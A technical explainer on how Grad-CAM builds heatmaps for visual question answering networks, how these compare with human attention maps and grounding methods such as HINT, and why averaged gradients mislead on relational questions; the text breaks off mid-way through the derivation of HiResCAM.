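# Grad-CAM heatmaps as explanations of visual question answering, and why they are hard to read for relational questions

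## Visual question answering and how Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image, such as "How many bikes are there?" The answer is usually one to three words long. Most VQA systems are neural networks, which return an answer without an explanation of how they reached it. Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, is a widely used method for recovering part of that explanation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for networks that classify photographs, write captions or answer questions. The method produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows how important each part of the image was to one chosen answer.

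A photograph might show a fire hydrant in front of a wall with six coloured shapes on it, one of them a pink square. Someone asks the network, "What colour is the hydrant?" Only the hydrant matters here, so a good heatmap would have warm colours on the hydrant and cold colours everywhere else. Warm colours on the pavement instead would be a reason for distrust, even if the answer was right.

In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) asked a network, "Which shape is furthest from the pink square?" This is a relational question because its answer depends on how two or more objects stand to each other. The pink square is the object of interest, meaning the object named in the question, from which distance is measured. A reader would want the heatmap to highlight the pink square and the shape furthest from it, the pair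 that Lerman and colleagues marked as relevant in their test images. Ideally, it would also show which of the two is the starting point and which is the answer. The four remaining shapes matter too, because moving one of them far enough from the pink square would change the answer.

### From an image and a question to an answer

The classic VQA model has one network for the image, another for the question, a step that combines their outputs, and a classifier that picks from a fixed list of answers. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) described an early and influential version and a dataset that includes 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs.

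The image goes through a convolutional network, which slides small filters over it. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature is present at each place. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers use the output of earlier ones to detect larger, more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, on a coarser grid. Agrawal and colleagues used VGGNet, a ready-made network for recognising objects in photographs, and took the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer as a summary of the image. That layer comes after the feature maps and has no grid, so its numbers describe the image as a whole.

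The question goes through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes one word at a time and updates a running summary of 2,048 numbers. One further layer for the image and one for the question shrink each summary to 1,024 numbers. The network then combines the two summaries by multiplying the first number of one by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on. A final stack of layers turns the result into one number, the answer score, for each candidate answer. The softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network outputs the most probable answer.

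The candidates were the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. They covered 82.67% of people's answers, so the network could not give roughly one answer in six. Other list sizes also work. Doubling the list raised accuracy by 0.40 percentage points, and the network that *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analyses chooses among 3,000.

With this design the network reached an accuracy of 58.16%. On a separate portion of the test data, the full network scored 57.75%, and a version that never received the image still scored 50.39%. The network could therefore have answered many of the questions it got right from their wording alone. A heatmap covers only the image side of the computation, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

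A fixed list of answers is convenient for Grad-CAM because each answer has a single score to explain. Most VQA systems in use in 2026, however, are transformers that generate answers word by word, so Grad-CAM needs some adaptation to work on them.

### CLEVR: questions with known steps

In a photograph, it is hard to tell which parts are needed to answer a question correctly. This is much clearer in CLEVR, a dataset that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to find out whether VQA networks reason about images or exploit biases in the data. To test this, they wanted full control over both the images and the questions. CLEVR contains 100,000 computer-generated images and almost a million questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The questions use four spatial relations (left, right, behind and in front) and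 also ask about objects that share a size, colour, material or shape.

Every question comes with a program, a series of elementary steps that yields the answer when a computer runs it on the list of objects in the scene. Questions that chain simple steps in this way are called compositional, and many of them are also relational. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has seven steps:

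1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep only the cylinders.
3. Check that there is exactly one.
4. Find everything behind it.
5. Keep only the cubes.
6. Check that there is exactly one.
7. Read off its colour.

Johnson and colleagues run this program on a scene with a small cube, a cylinder behind it and a large cube at the back. Step 2 keeps the cylinder, step 4 returns the large cube, step 5 removes nothing, and step 7 outputs "brown". Anyone who has the program therefore knows which objects each step picked out.

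Both cubes in this example are brown, so a network that ignored the cylinder and reported the colour of either cube would also be right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest version of a question that still gives the same answer its effective question, which here is "What color is the cube?" When they tested networks on questions about an object's attributes, accuracy fell as the effective question grew longer, but not as the full program did. This is what we would expect if the networks could skip steps that didn't affect the answer. So if a heatmap does not highlight the cylinder, it may be misrepresenting what the network used, or the network may have skipped the cylinder.

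### The Relation Network: comparing every pair of places

The best network in the original CLEVR tests answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", all the networks scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, designed a network with comparison built in. A convolutional network first turns the image into a stack of feature maps. Taking the value of every map at one cell of the grid gives a list of numbers that describes that place. Santoro and colleagues add the coordinates of the cell to this list and call the result an "object", although a cell may just as well cover half a sphere or a piece of bare floor. The Relation Network then computes its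 answer $a$ from all the objects $o_i$ and the question summary $q$:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $g$ is a small network that takes two cells and the question, and $f$ is another small network that turns the sum into answer scores. An 8 by 8 grid of cells gives 64 objects and 4,096 ordered pairs, and $g$ processes every pair. Because $g$ also receives the question, it can learn to produce useful output for relevant pairs and mostly ignore the rest. If the question is about a large sphere, the relations between small cubes probably don't matter.

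The Relation Network reached 95.5% accuracy on CLEVR overall and 97.1% on the questions that compare attributes. CLEVR is no longer a hard test for specialised networks, though *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks for vision-language models, still describes it as a diagnostic of compositional reasoning.

CLEVR's relations do not include distance. To cover it, Santoro and colleagues made a simpler dataset called Sort-of-CLEVR, with flat images of six squares and circles, each in a different colour. Every image has ten relational questions and ten non-relational ones. The pink-square question comes from a variant of this dataset on which Lerman and colleagues trained a Relation Network. The answer to such a question is a word such as "circle", so Grad-CAM explains the score for "circle", whichever circle the network may have selected.

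### From an answer score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on a trained network without changing it. The user runs the network on an image and a question, then chooses an answer, $c$, to explain. This is usually the network's own answer, but it can be any candidate. If the network answered "red" to the hydrant question, the user can also make a heatmap for "yellow". Grad-CAM explains the answer's score before the softmax, $y^c$, rather than its probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of "red" can rise merely because the score for "yellow" fell, even if the score for "red" stayed the same.

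Selvaraju and colleagues compute the heatmap from the last convolutional layer, which they regard as the best compromise between meaning and location. Its features are about as abstract as they get before the fully connected layers discard the spatial grid. Heatmaps from earlier layers were progressively worse. They attribute this to features that cover a smaller part of the image and respond to less meaningful detail.

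Let $A^k$ denote feature map $k$ in this layer and $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the answer score $y^c$ would rise if this value increased slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same. A positive gradient means that slightly more of the feature at that location would raise the score, and a negative gradient means that it would lower it. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all of these gradients in a single backward pass through the network.

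Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions of each map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is one weight per feature map, which estimates how much the feature counts for or against answer $c$. If a map responds to red surfaces, its weight for the answer "red" will probably be positive. The same weight applies at every position in the map.

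To get back to places, the method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the maps and replaces negative values by zero. The function that does the replacing is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they want only the places that support the answer. They argue that places with negative values are likely to belong to other categories. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen category and located objects less well.

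$L^c$ has the same coarse resolution as the feature maps. For VGGNet this is 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring cells, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. This enlargement produces the soft round blobs of a typical Grad-CAM picture, so their edges do not mark the outlines of objects. Software usually rescales the values before colouring them, so that the highest value in each image gets the hottest colour. Equally red patches in two heatmaps can therefore represent very different values.

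Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is much less computation than covering up patches of the image one after another and recording how the score changes. However, its weights are approximate, because they treat the computation between the feature maps and the answer score as roughly linear. On 2,510 photographs, using a network that classifies images, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with the covering-up method, with a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM builds on, reached 0.208.

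### A worked example

Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose that $A^1$ responds to red surfaces and finds one at the top left, where the hydrant stands, while $A^2$ responds to leaves and finds some at the bottom right:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The question is "What colour is the hydrant?" and the chosen answer is "red". Say that backpropagation gives the gradients 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the four cells of $A^1$. Their average is 0.5, and this is the weight of the map. For $A^2$ the gradients are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, with an average of −0.2. The weighted sum is then

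$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and after the ReLU

$$L^{\text{red}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap is warm at the top left, with a value of 2, and zero everywhere else. The top right is zero because neither feature is present there, while the bottom right is zero because the leaves counted against "red". Both areas look cold, so a viewer can't tell from the heatmap which reason applies.

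Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that highlights the regions that count against the answer. Reversing the sign of all the gradients changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.2, and the heatmap then has 0.6 at the bottom right and zero at the top left. They call this a counterfactual explanation because removing what is in the warm region should make the network more confident of its answer.

The ReLU also makes the heatmap blank if the weighted sum is zero or negative in every cell. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) got some blank heatmaps when they applied Grad-CAM to a Relation Network, and they excluded these from their analysis.

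### How the question enters the heatmap

Nothing in the two formulas refers to the question, and yet the heatmap has to change with it if it is to be of any use for VQA. In the classic pipeline the question comes in entirely through the gradients. The convolutional network processes the image alone, so the feature maps $A^k$ are the same whatever anyone asks. The question appears only at the fusion step. If $u_d$ is one number in the image summary and $v_d$ the matching number in the question summary, the network computes their product $z_d = u_d v_d$, and by the rules of differentiation

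$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial u_d} = v_d\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_d}$$

Every gradient is multiplied by a number that comes from the question on its way back to the feature maps. Where this number, $v_d$, is close to zero, the corresponding part of the image summary has almost no effect on the answer, and feature maps that act only through that part get a weight close to zero.

In the small example, asking a different question about the same image would not change $A^1$ and $A^2$. For the question "What is next to the hydrant?" and the answer "bush", the weights might be −0.1 for red surfaces and 0.6 for leaves. The weighted sum would then be −0.4 at the top left and 1.8 at the bottom right, so the heatmap would highlight the leaves instead of the hydrant.

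The same is true of a Relation Network, since its question summary goes into $g$, after the convolutional layers. The gradient at one cell sums the effects of all the pairs that include it. Lerman and colleagues write out Grad-CAM for this case cell by cell, using the expression above without the constant $1/Z$ and the ReLU.

In some other networks the question also changes the feature maps. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) uses the question summary to compute a factor $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each feature map $F$, and replaces the map with $\gamma F + \beta$. A factor of zero removes the map's pattern, and a negative factor inverts it. The network does this in four successive blocks and reaches 97.7% on CLEVR, slightly above the Relation Network. If Grad-CAM is computed at a layer inside or after these blocks, both the feature maps and the gradients depend on the question,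 while at a layer before them only the gradients do. Two heatmaps from the same network can therefore differ because they were computed at different layers, which is a good reason to check the layer before comparing heatmaps from different papers.

Arras and colleagues consider this dependence on the question a strong reason to test explanation methods on VQA. An image classifier processes the image in much the same way for every category until its last layer, so it is unsurprising if its heatmaps for different categories look alike. In VQA, different questions about the same image should give different heatmaps, and an explanation method that cannot produce them has failed.

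### CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM grew out of an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for image classifiers of one particular build. In these networks the last convolutional layer leads straight to the output. The network averages each feature map into a single number, multiplies this number by a learned weight $w^c_k$ for class $c$, and adds up the results to get the class score. CAM puts the same weights on the maps themselves, before the averaging:

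$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Apart from a constant, the values of this map add up exactly to the class score, so CAM divides the score among the places in the image. But few networks have the architecture CAM requires. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from well-known classifiers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. CAM doesn't work for VQA, because the model combines the feature maps with the question before it produces an answer.

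Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM wherever CAM applies. If the score is $y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, then its gradient with respect to every cell of map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, so averaging over the cells gives the same value and loses nothing. The constant $1/Z$ disappears when the software rescales the heatmap. In a VQA network, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences. The heatmap also becomes an estimate that holds for small changes to the feature maps, rather than an exact division of the score.

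Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to the coarse heatmap by combining Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back to the pixels and, at each ReLU, keeps it only where it is positive and the unit was active. This produces sharp images of edges and textures, but they look nearly the same for any answer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such an image, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap. For a photograph of a cat and a dog and the category "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

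Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM with 43 online workers. The workers saw visualizations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to name the kind being visualized. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone, a clear improvement but still a modest score for a choice between two categories. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation result, so it is zero wherever the heatmap is zero. For a relational question, this means that if Grad-CAM misses the pink square, Guided Grad-CAM misses it too.

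## The first Grad-CAM maps for visual questions, and how they compare with where people look

Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a way to find out why networks fail. They argued that when AI is much weaker than people at a task, as it was at VQA in 2016, explanations are useful mainly because they help researchers find the failures and decide what to work on. They wanted a visual explanation to pick out the region that belongs to the chosen answer and show it in fine detail, so they added Guided Grad-CAM.

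### The fire hydrant

For their VQA example, Selvaraju and colleagues used a classic network without an attention mechanism (a component that computes weights over image regions). They gave it a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red lower part and a yellow cap, asked what colour the hydrant is, and made a heatmap for each of three answers. For "red", the heatmap covers the lower part of the hydrant. For "yellow", it is on the cap, and for "yellow and red", it covers the whole hydrant.

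The image and question are the same each time, so the example shows that the heatmap depends on the answer, unlike the pictures from Guided Backpropagation.

The example does not show that the network understood the question. A network that ignored the word "hydrant" and raised the score for "red" whenever it found something red could produce the same heatmaps. A photograph with a red car next to the hydrant would be a better test, because a good heatmap for "red" would have to leave out the car.

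A Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight a region for an answer even when the network gives that answer a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. They altered it imperceptibly so that an image classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one close to zero. The heatmap for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to locate cats, but someone who saw only the heatmap could not tell that the probability of "tiger cat" was close to zero.

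### The evidence from image classifiers

Most of the early evidence for Grad-CAM comes from networks that classify photographs. The study with 43 online workers covered 90 pairs of image and category, with nine ratings for each picture. Guessing between the two categories would have been right about 50% of the time. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, but did slightly worse than guessing with Guided Backpropagation.

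In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from two classifiers, one known to be more accurate. Both had classified every image in the study correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the explanations. They rated the classifiers' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring the more accurate one. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The explanations helped people pick the better classifier, but Guided Backpropagation, the older method, already provided most of that benefit.

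The comparison with occlusion, which covers up patches of the image, was meant to test whether the heatmaps were faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computed. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for the older Guided Backpropagation. Agreement was weak for all three.

The most persuasive example is probably a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. They then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the classifier with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

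### How the human attention maps were made

For VQA, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). To make these maps, Das and colleagues gave online workers a blurred photograph and a question, and asked them to sharpen the parts that help to answer it by rubbing over them with the mouse. They did not track eye movements.

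Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred photograph and the question, and typed an answer, which often produced incomplete maps. Asked how many players are visible, a worker might sharpen two players, answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version workers also saw the correct answer, and in the third they saw the sharp original as well. To compare the versions, the researchers showed the partly sharpened photographs to other people and asked them the same questions. These people were right 75.2% of the time with photographs from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% for fully sharp photographs. The researchers chose the second version, whose maps contain nearly everything a person needs to answer the question.

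A human attention map records what someone who already knows the answer thinks another person has to see clearly. It may leave out things the answer depends on. For "Which shape is furthest from the pink square?", a worker could reasonably leave the pink square blurred, because its colour and position would still be visible.

About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation question, which makes it possible to measure how well people agree. They shrank each map to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by attention and correlated the rankings. The average correlation between people was 0.623.

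### How good is a correlation of 0.136?

On the same 1,374 question-image pairs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM and the human maps. They emphasise that random maps score zero and that the network was not trained to find the right regions. Zero is an easy baseline to beat, though. Das and colleagues also tested a blob in the middle of the image, identical for every question, and it scored 0.458. People tend to ask about things in the middle of a photograph, so a map can match the human maps fairly well without using the question or the image.

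In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) tested two other explanation methods on the same VQA network and the same pairs. The table shows all these results.

| Map compared with the human attention maps | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | Das and colleagues |
| Model of where people look without a question | 0.497 | Das and colleagues |
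| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.458 | Das and colleagues |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.292 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Attention maps of two VQA models | 0.246 to 0.264 | Das and colleagues |
| Occlusion | 0.173 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | 0.136 | Selvaraju and colleagues |
| Random map | 0.000 | Das and colleagues |

Grad-CAM has the lowest score of any method except random maps. The ReLU may be part of the reason, since it sets every negative cell to zero, so those cells can't be ranked against each other. The preference for the centre also distorts the comparison. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with the central blob, the model of where people look without a question fell to −0.063, while the best VQA attention map reached 0.114. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report this figure for Grad-CAM, so it's unclear how much of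 its 0.136 comes from highlighting the middle.

### Agreement with people measures plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Comparing heatmaps with human attention maps measures plausibility, but a plausible heatmap may not be faithful. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, describe a network that answers "yellow" when asked what colour the bananas are, however ripe they look. If the network takes this answer from the wording of the question, a heatmap that highlights the bananas will match human attention maps but mislead people about where the answer came from. If the network relies on the produce stand behind the bananas, a faithful heatmap will highlight the stand and score poorly for agreement with people.

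A low correlation with where people look could mean that the heatmap is wrong about the network, or that the network relies on regions people don't use. The occlusion result points towards the second explanation, because occlusion directly measures what happens when part of the image is hidden, yet its correlation was only 0.173. Guided Backpropagation agreed best with people in this comparison, although on the image classifier it had agreed less well with occlusion than Grad-CAM did. The networks and tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to choose an explanation method by how well its maps match where people look.

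In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) later tested the link between plausible explanations and correct answers on about four million answers from VQA networks. They measured each explanation's plausibility, and tested its faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance that the answer was correct rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. Anyone who infers from a sensible heatmap that the answer is probably right is therefore assuming that the heatmap is faithful.

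### HINT: training networks to use the same regions as people

If networks rely on the wrong regions, perhaps training can correct them. This is the idea behind HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), the method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2019. They applied it to a VQA network called UpDn, in which an object detector first proposes regions of the image, such as a box around the hydrant. Each region $r$ has a list of features $P^r_i$, and its importance for the correct answer is the sum of the gradients of that answer's score $y$:

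$$\alpha^r = \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial P^r_i}$$

This is similar to Grad-CAM but omits the multiplication by the feature values and the ReLU. HINT ranks the regions twice, once by this importance and once by how much attention people gave them. For every pair of regions that the network orders differently from people, it adds a penalty equal to the difference between the network's two importances. For example, if people attend to the hydrant more than to the wall, but the network's importances are 0.2 for the hydrant and 0.5 for the wall, the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces these penalties together with the usual penalty for wrong answers.

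The main test was VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors), which rearranges a standard VQA dataset so that the answers to each type of question have different frequencies in the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ...?" might be "tennis" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set. A network that has learned to output "tennis" without using the image will do badly.

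HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%, using human attention maps for only about 6% of the data. On the standard dataset, accuracy rose from 62.85% to 63.38%. The correlation between the network's importances and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the network's attention weights to match the human maps, but accuracy on VQA-CP was only 39.37%. They argued that attention weights are a poor target because later layers may not use them. In their occlusion test, the effect of removing a region correlated at 0.48 with the gradient-based importances and at only 0.10 with the attention weights.

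All this looked like strong evidence that better grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant parts of the image, had made the network more accurate. Oddly, though, accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27% on yes/no questions but by only about three points on the large group of questions with other kinds of answers, and it fell slightly on questions about numbers.

### The same gain with the wrong regions

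In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the control experiment. They retrained UpDn with HINT but reversed the human scores, so that the network had to treat the regions people ignored as the most important. In other versions they used random scores, either fixed at the start or redrawn in every pass through the data. If HINT works because the network learns to use the right regions, all these versions should fail.

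| Training of UpDn | Training set | Test set, all questions | Test set, yes/no | Test set, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without HINT | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, regions people used | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, regions people ignored | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 |

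The figures are percentage accuracies on VQA-CP. They are nearly identical for right, wrong and random regions, and significance tests found no significant difference between these versions (every p-value was at least 0.3). The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. A second method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), gave the same result, with accuracies between 49.1% and 49.2% whichever regions it used.

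Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra penalty stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell by about ten points or more in every version of HINT. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. A network that becomes less biased towards "no" will therefore do better on the test, even if it has learned nothing new about images. This fits the jump in accuracy on yes/no questions very well.

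To check this, they replaced the regions with a penalty on the network for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% on VQA-CP, slightly more than HINT.

HINT had some effect on the network's region importances. Their correlation with human attention was 0.102 after training with the correct human maps, compared with 0.011 for the original network and −0.005 for the version trained on ignored regions. But the network's most important region was among the three that mattered most to people in only 29.76% of the correct answers. Shrestha and colleagues also caution against relying on selected pictures, because one can find correct answers with sensible regions and correct answers with irrelevant ones, and this caution applies to the fire hydrant example too.

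### Later tests of whether VQA models use the right regions

Human annotations can still be useful despite this negative result. Ying and colleagues found no significant gain from HINT on any of three datasets, but their own method, VisFIS, did better. It also trains the network to answer correctly when only the important regions are present, and to give low-confidence answers when they are all missing. On synthetic images with shifted answer frequencies, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.80% to 43.78%. Accuracy fell to 33.28% when random regions replaced the correct ones, so VisFIS, unlike HINT, passes the random-region test.

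Some of HINT's trouble may also come from the data. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the object detector had given the network all the objects needed for the answer, correctly recognised, for only 30% of their training questions. In the other cases, a method like HINT often rewarded the network for relying on a region that did not contain the information. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested on questions with complete inputs and shifted answer frequencies. Accuracy was 62.54% without any grounding method, 64.17% with HINT and 68.84% with VisFIS. Training the attention weights directly, which had failed in the original HINT experiments, gave 66.17%.

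Removing regions is a more direct way to find out what a network relies on. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) ran each question with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. They counted an answer as well grounded if it stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones. Depending on the model, 22.59% to 36.23% of answers were well grounded. One transformer answered 70.52% of the questions correctly, but only 26.37% of its answers were well grounded. HINT raised the share for UpDn from 25.44% to 26.03%, and VisFIS raised it to 32.58%. The true shares could be somewhat higher because some annotations are incomplete (a question about a football shirt may mark one player when several wear the same shirt).

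Reich and colleagues then checked whether importance scores could distinguish well-grounded answers from the rest. The gradient-based scores used in HINT, which they call Grad-CAM, ranked the relevant objects highest nearly as often for badly grounded answers (8.5%) as for well-grounded ones (10.4%). UpDn's attention weights did so for 26.6% of badly grounded answers and 60.9% of well-grounded ones. The HINT occlusion test had suggested the opposite about gradients and attention. The two studies used different data and measures, and their disagreement makes it hard to assume that either kind of score is faithful in general.

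The test sets were part of the problem. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz applied the three-run test to VQA-CP. UpDn answered 14.16% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36.15% correctly with bad grounding, so a correct answer on VQA-CP is weak evidence that the network used the relevant regions. They built a stricter test by changing the relevant object in the network's input, for example from a cat to a dog, while keeping the question. Four networks that had scored 40% to 43% on the original questions scored 14% to 21% on this test. The same networks reached 59% to 64% after training on inputs with the missing objects added, so they could learn to use the right objects but had not done so in ordinary training.

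Researchers have found similar problems in newer vision-language models, which answer in free text and often write out their reasoning first. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), these models often attend to the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models that reason with both text and images make little use of the visual evidence in their reasoning.

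*Look at Where You Think* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 524 questions. The model answered 37.0% correctly when the relevant region was masked, compared with 59.2% when a mask of the same size covered an irrelevant region. So the model does use the relevant region, although it can answer some questions without it. The difference in accuracy was largest on questions about a single small object.

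Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also return to HINT's basic idea in *Saliency-R1*. They reward a vision-language model when its heatmap falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant parts of the image. Their heatmap method is faster than Grad-CAM, but they concede that it may be less faithful than methods based on gradients or occlusion. They report better reasoning and overall performance. As with HINT, retraining the model with the boxes in the wrong places would test whether the boxes are responsible for the improvement.

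## Why one heatmap cannot show a relation between two objects

Grad-CAM gives each place in an image one number, but the answer to a relational question depends on how objects relate to each other. Grad-CAM also averages gradients, which can highlight the wrong object, though several later methods reduce this problem. A deeper problem, which better averaging cannot fix, is that a gradient measures the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same, so it does not show how the effect of one object depends on another.

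### How averaging highlights the wrong object

Suppose an image shows two identical metal cubes, one to the left of a cylinder and one to the right, and the question is "What material is the cube left of the cylinder?" One feature map responds to metal cubes. For simplicity, it has only two cells, one for each cube, and both have the value 2. A network that has learned the relation should ignore the right cube, so we assume that the gradient of the score for "metal" is 1 at the left cube and 0 at the right cube.

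The average gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this weight. Each cube gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the cubes look equally important. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would give 2 for the left cube and 0 for the right one.

The error can be worse if the right-hand cube counts against the answer. The table shows the results before the ReLU.

| Gradients at the left and right cubes | Grad-CAM's weight | Grad-CAM's values | Each cell times its own gradient |
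|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

In the second row, Grad-CAM marks the cube on the right as support for "metal", although a stronger feature there would lower the score. In the third row, the gradients cancel out and the heatmap is blank, even though the cube on the left matters as much as before.

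A real network has more feature maps. The Relation Network that Santoro and colleagues trained on CLEVR has 24 in each convolutional layer, and some may have different values at the two cubes because of what is next to each cube. But a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so identical objects tend to produce similar values in most maps.

Relational questions are likely to produce gradients this uneven. In a Relation Network, unlike the networks that CAM was made for, the gradient differs from cell to cell because each cell belongs to different pairs. The pair of the left cube and the cylinder affects the answer, while the network must learn to ignore the pair of the right cube and the cylinder. The better it ignores that pair, the more the two gradients differ and the more information is lost by averaging them. Arras and colleagues also attribute Grad-CAM's poor results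 in their tests on CLEVR images to this dilution of the gradient.

### HiResCAM and the conditions for its proof

The obvious repair is to skip the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a method that multiplies every value in a feature map by the gradient at the same position, and then adds up the maps:

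$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This is the calculation in the last column of the table. Draelos and Carin prove that it is faithful for networks in which a single fully connected layer turns the last feature maps into scores. Such a layer has a separate weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for every position in every map, and the score is a weighted sum plus a constant:

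$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

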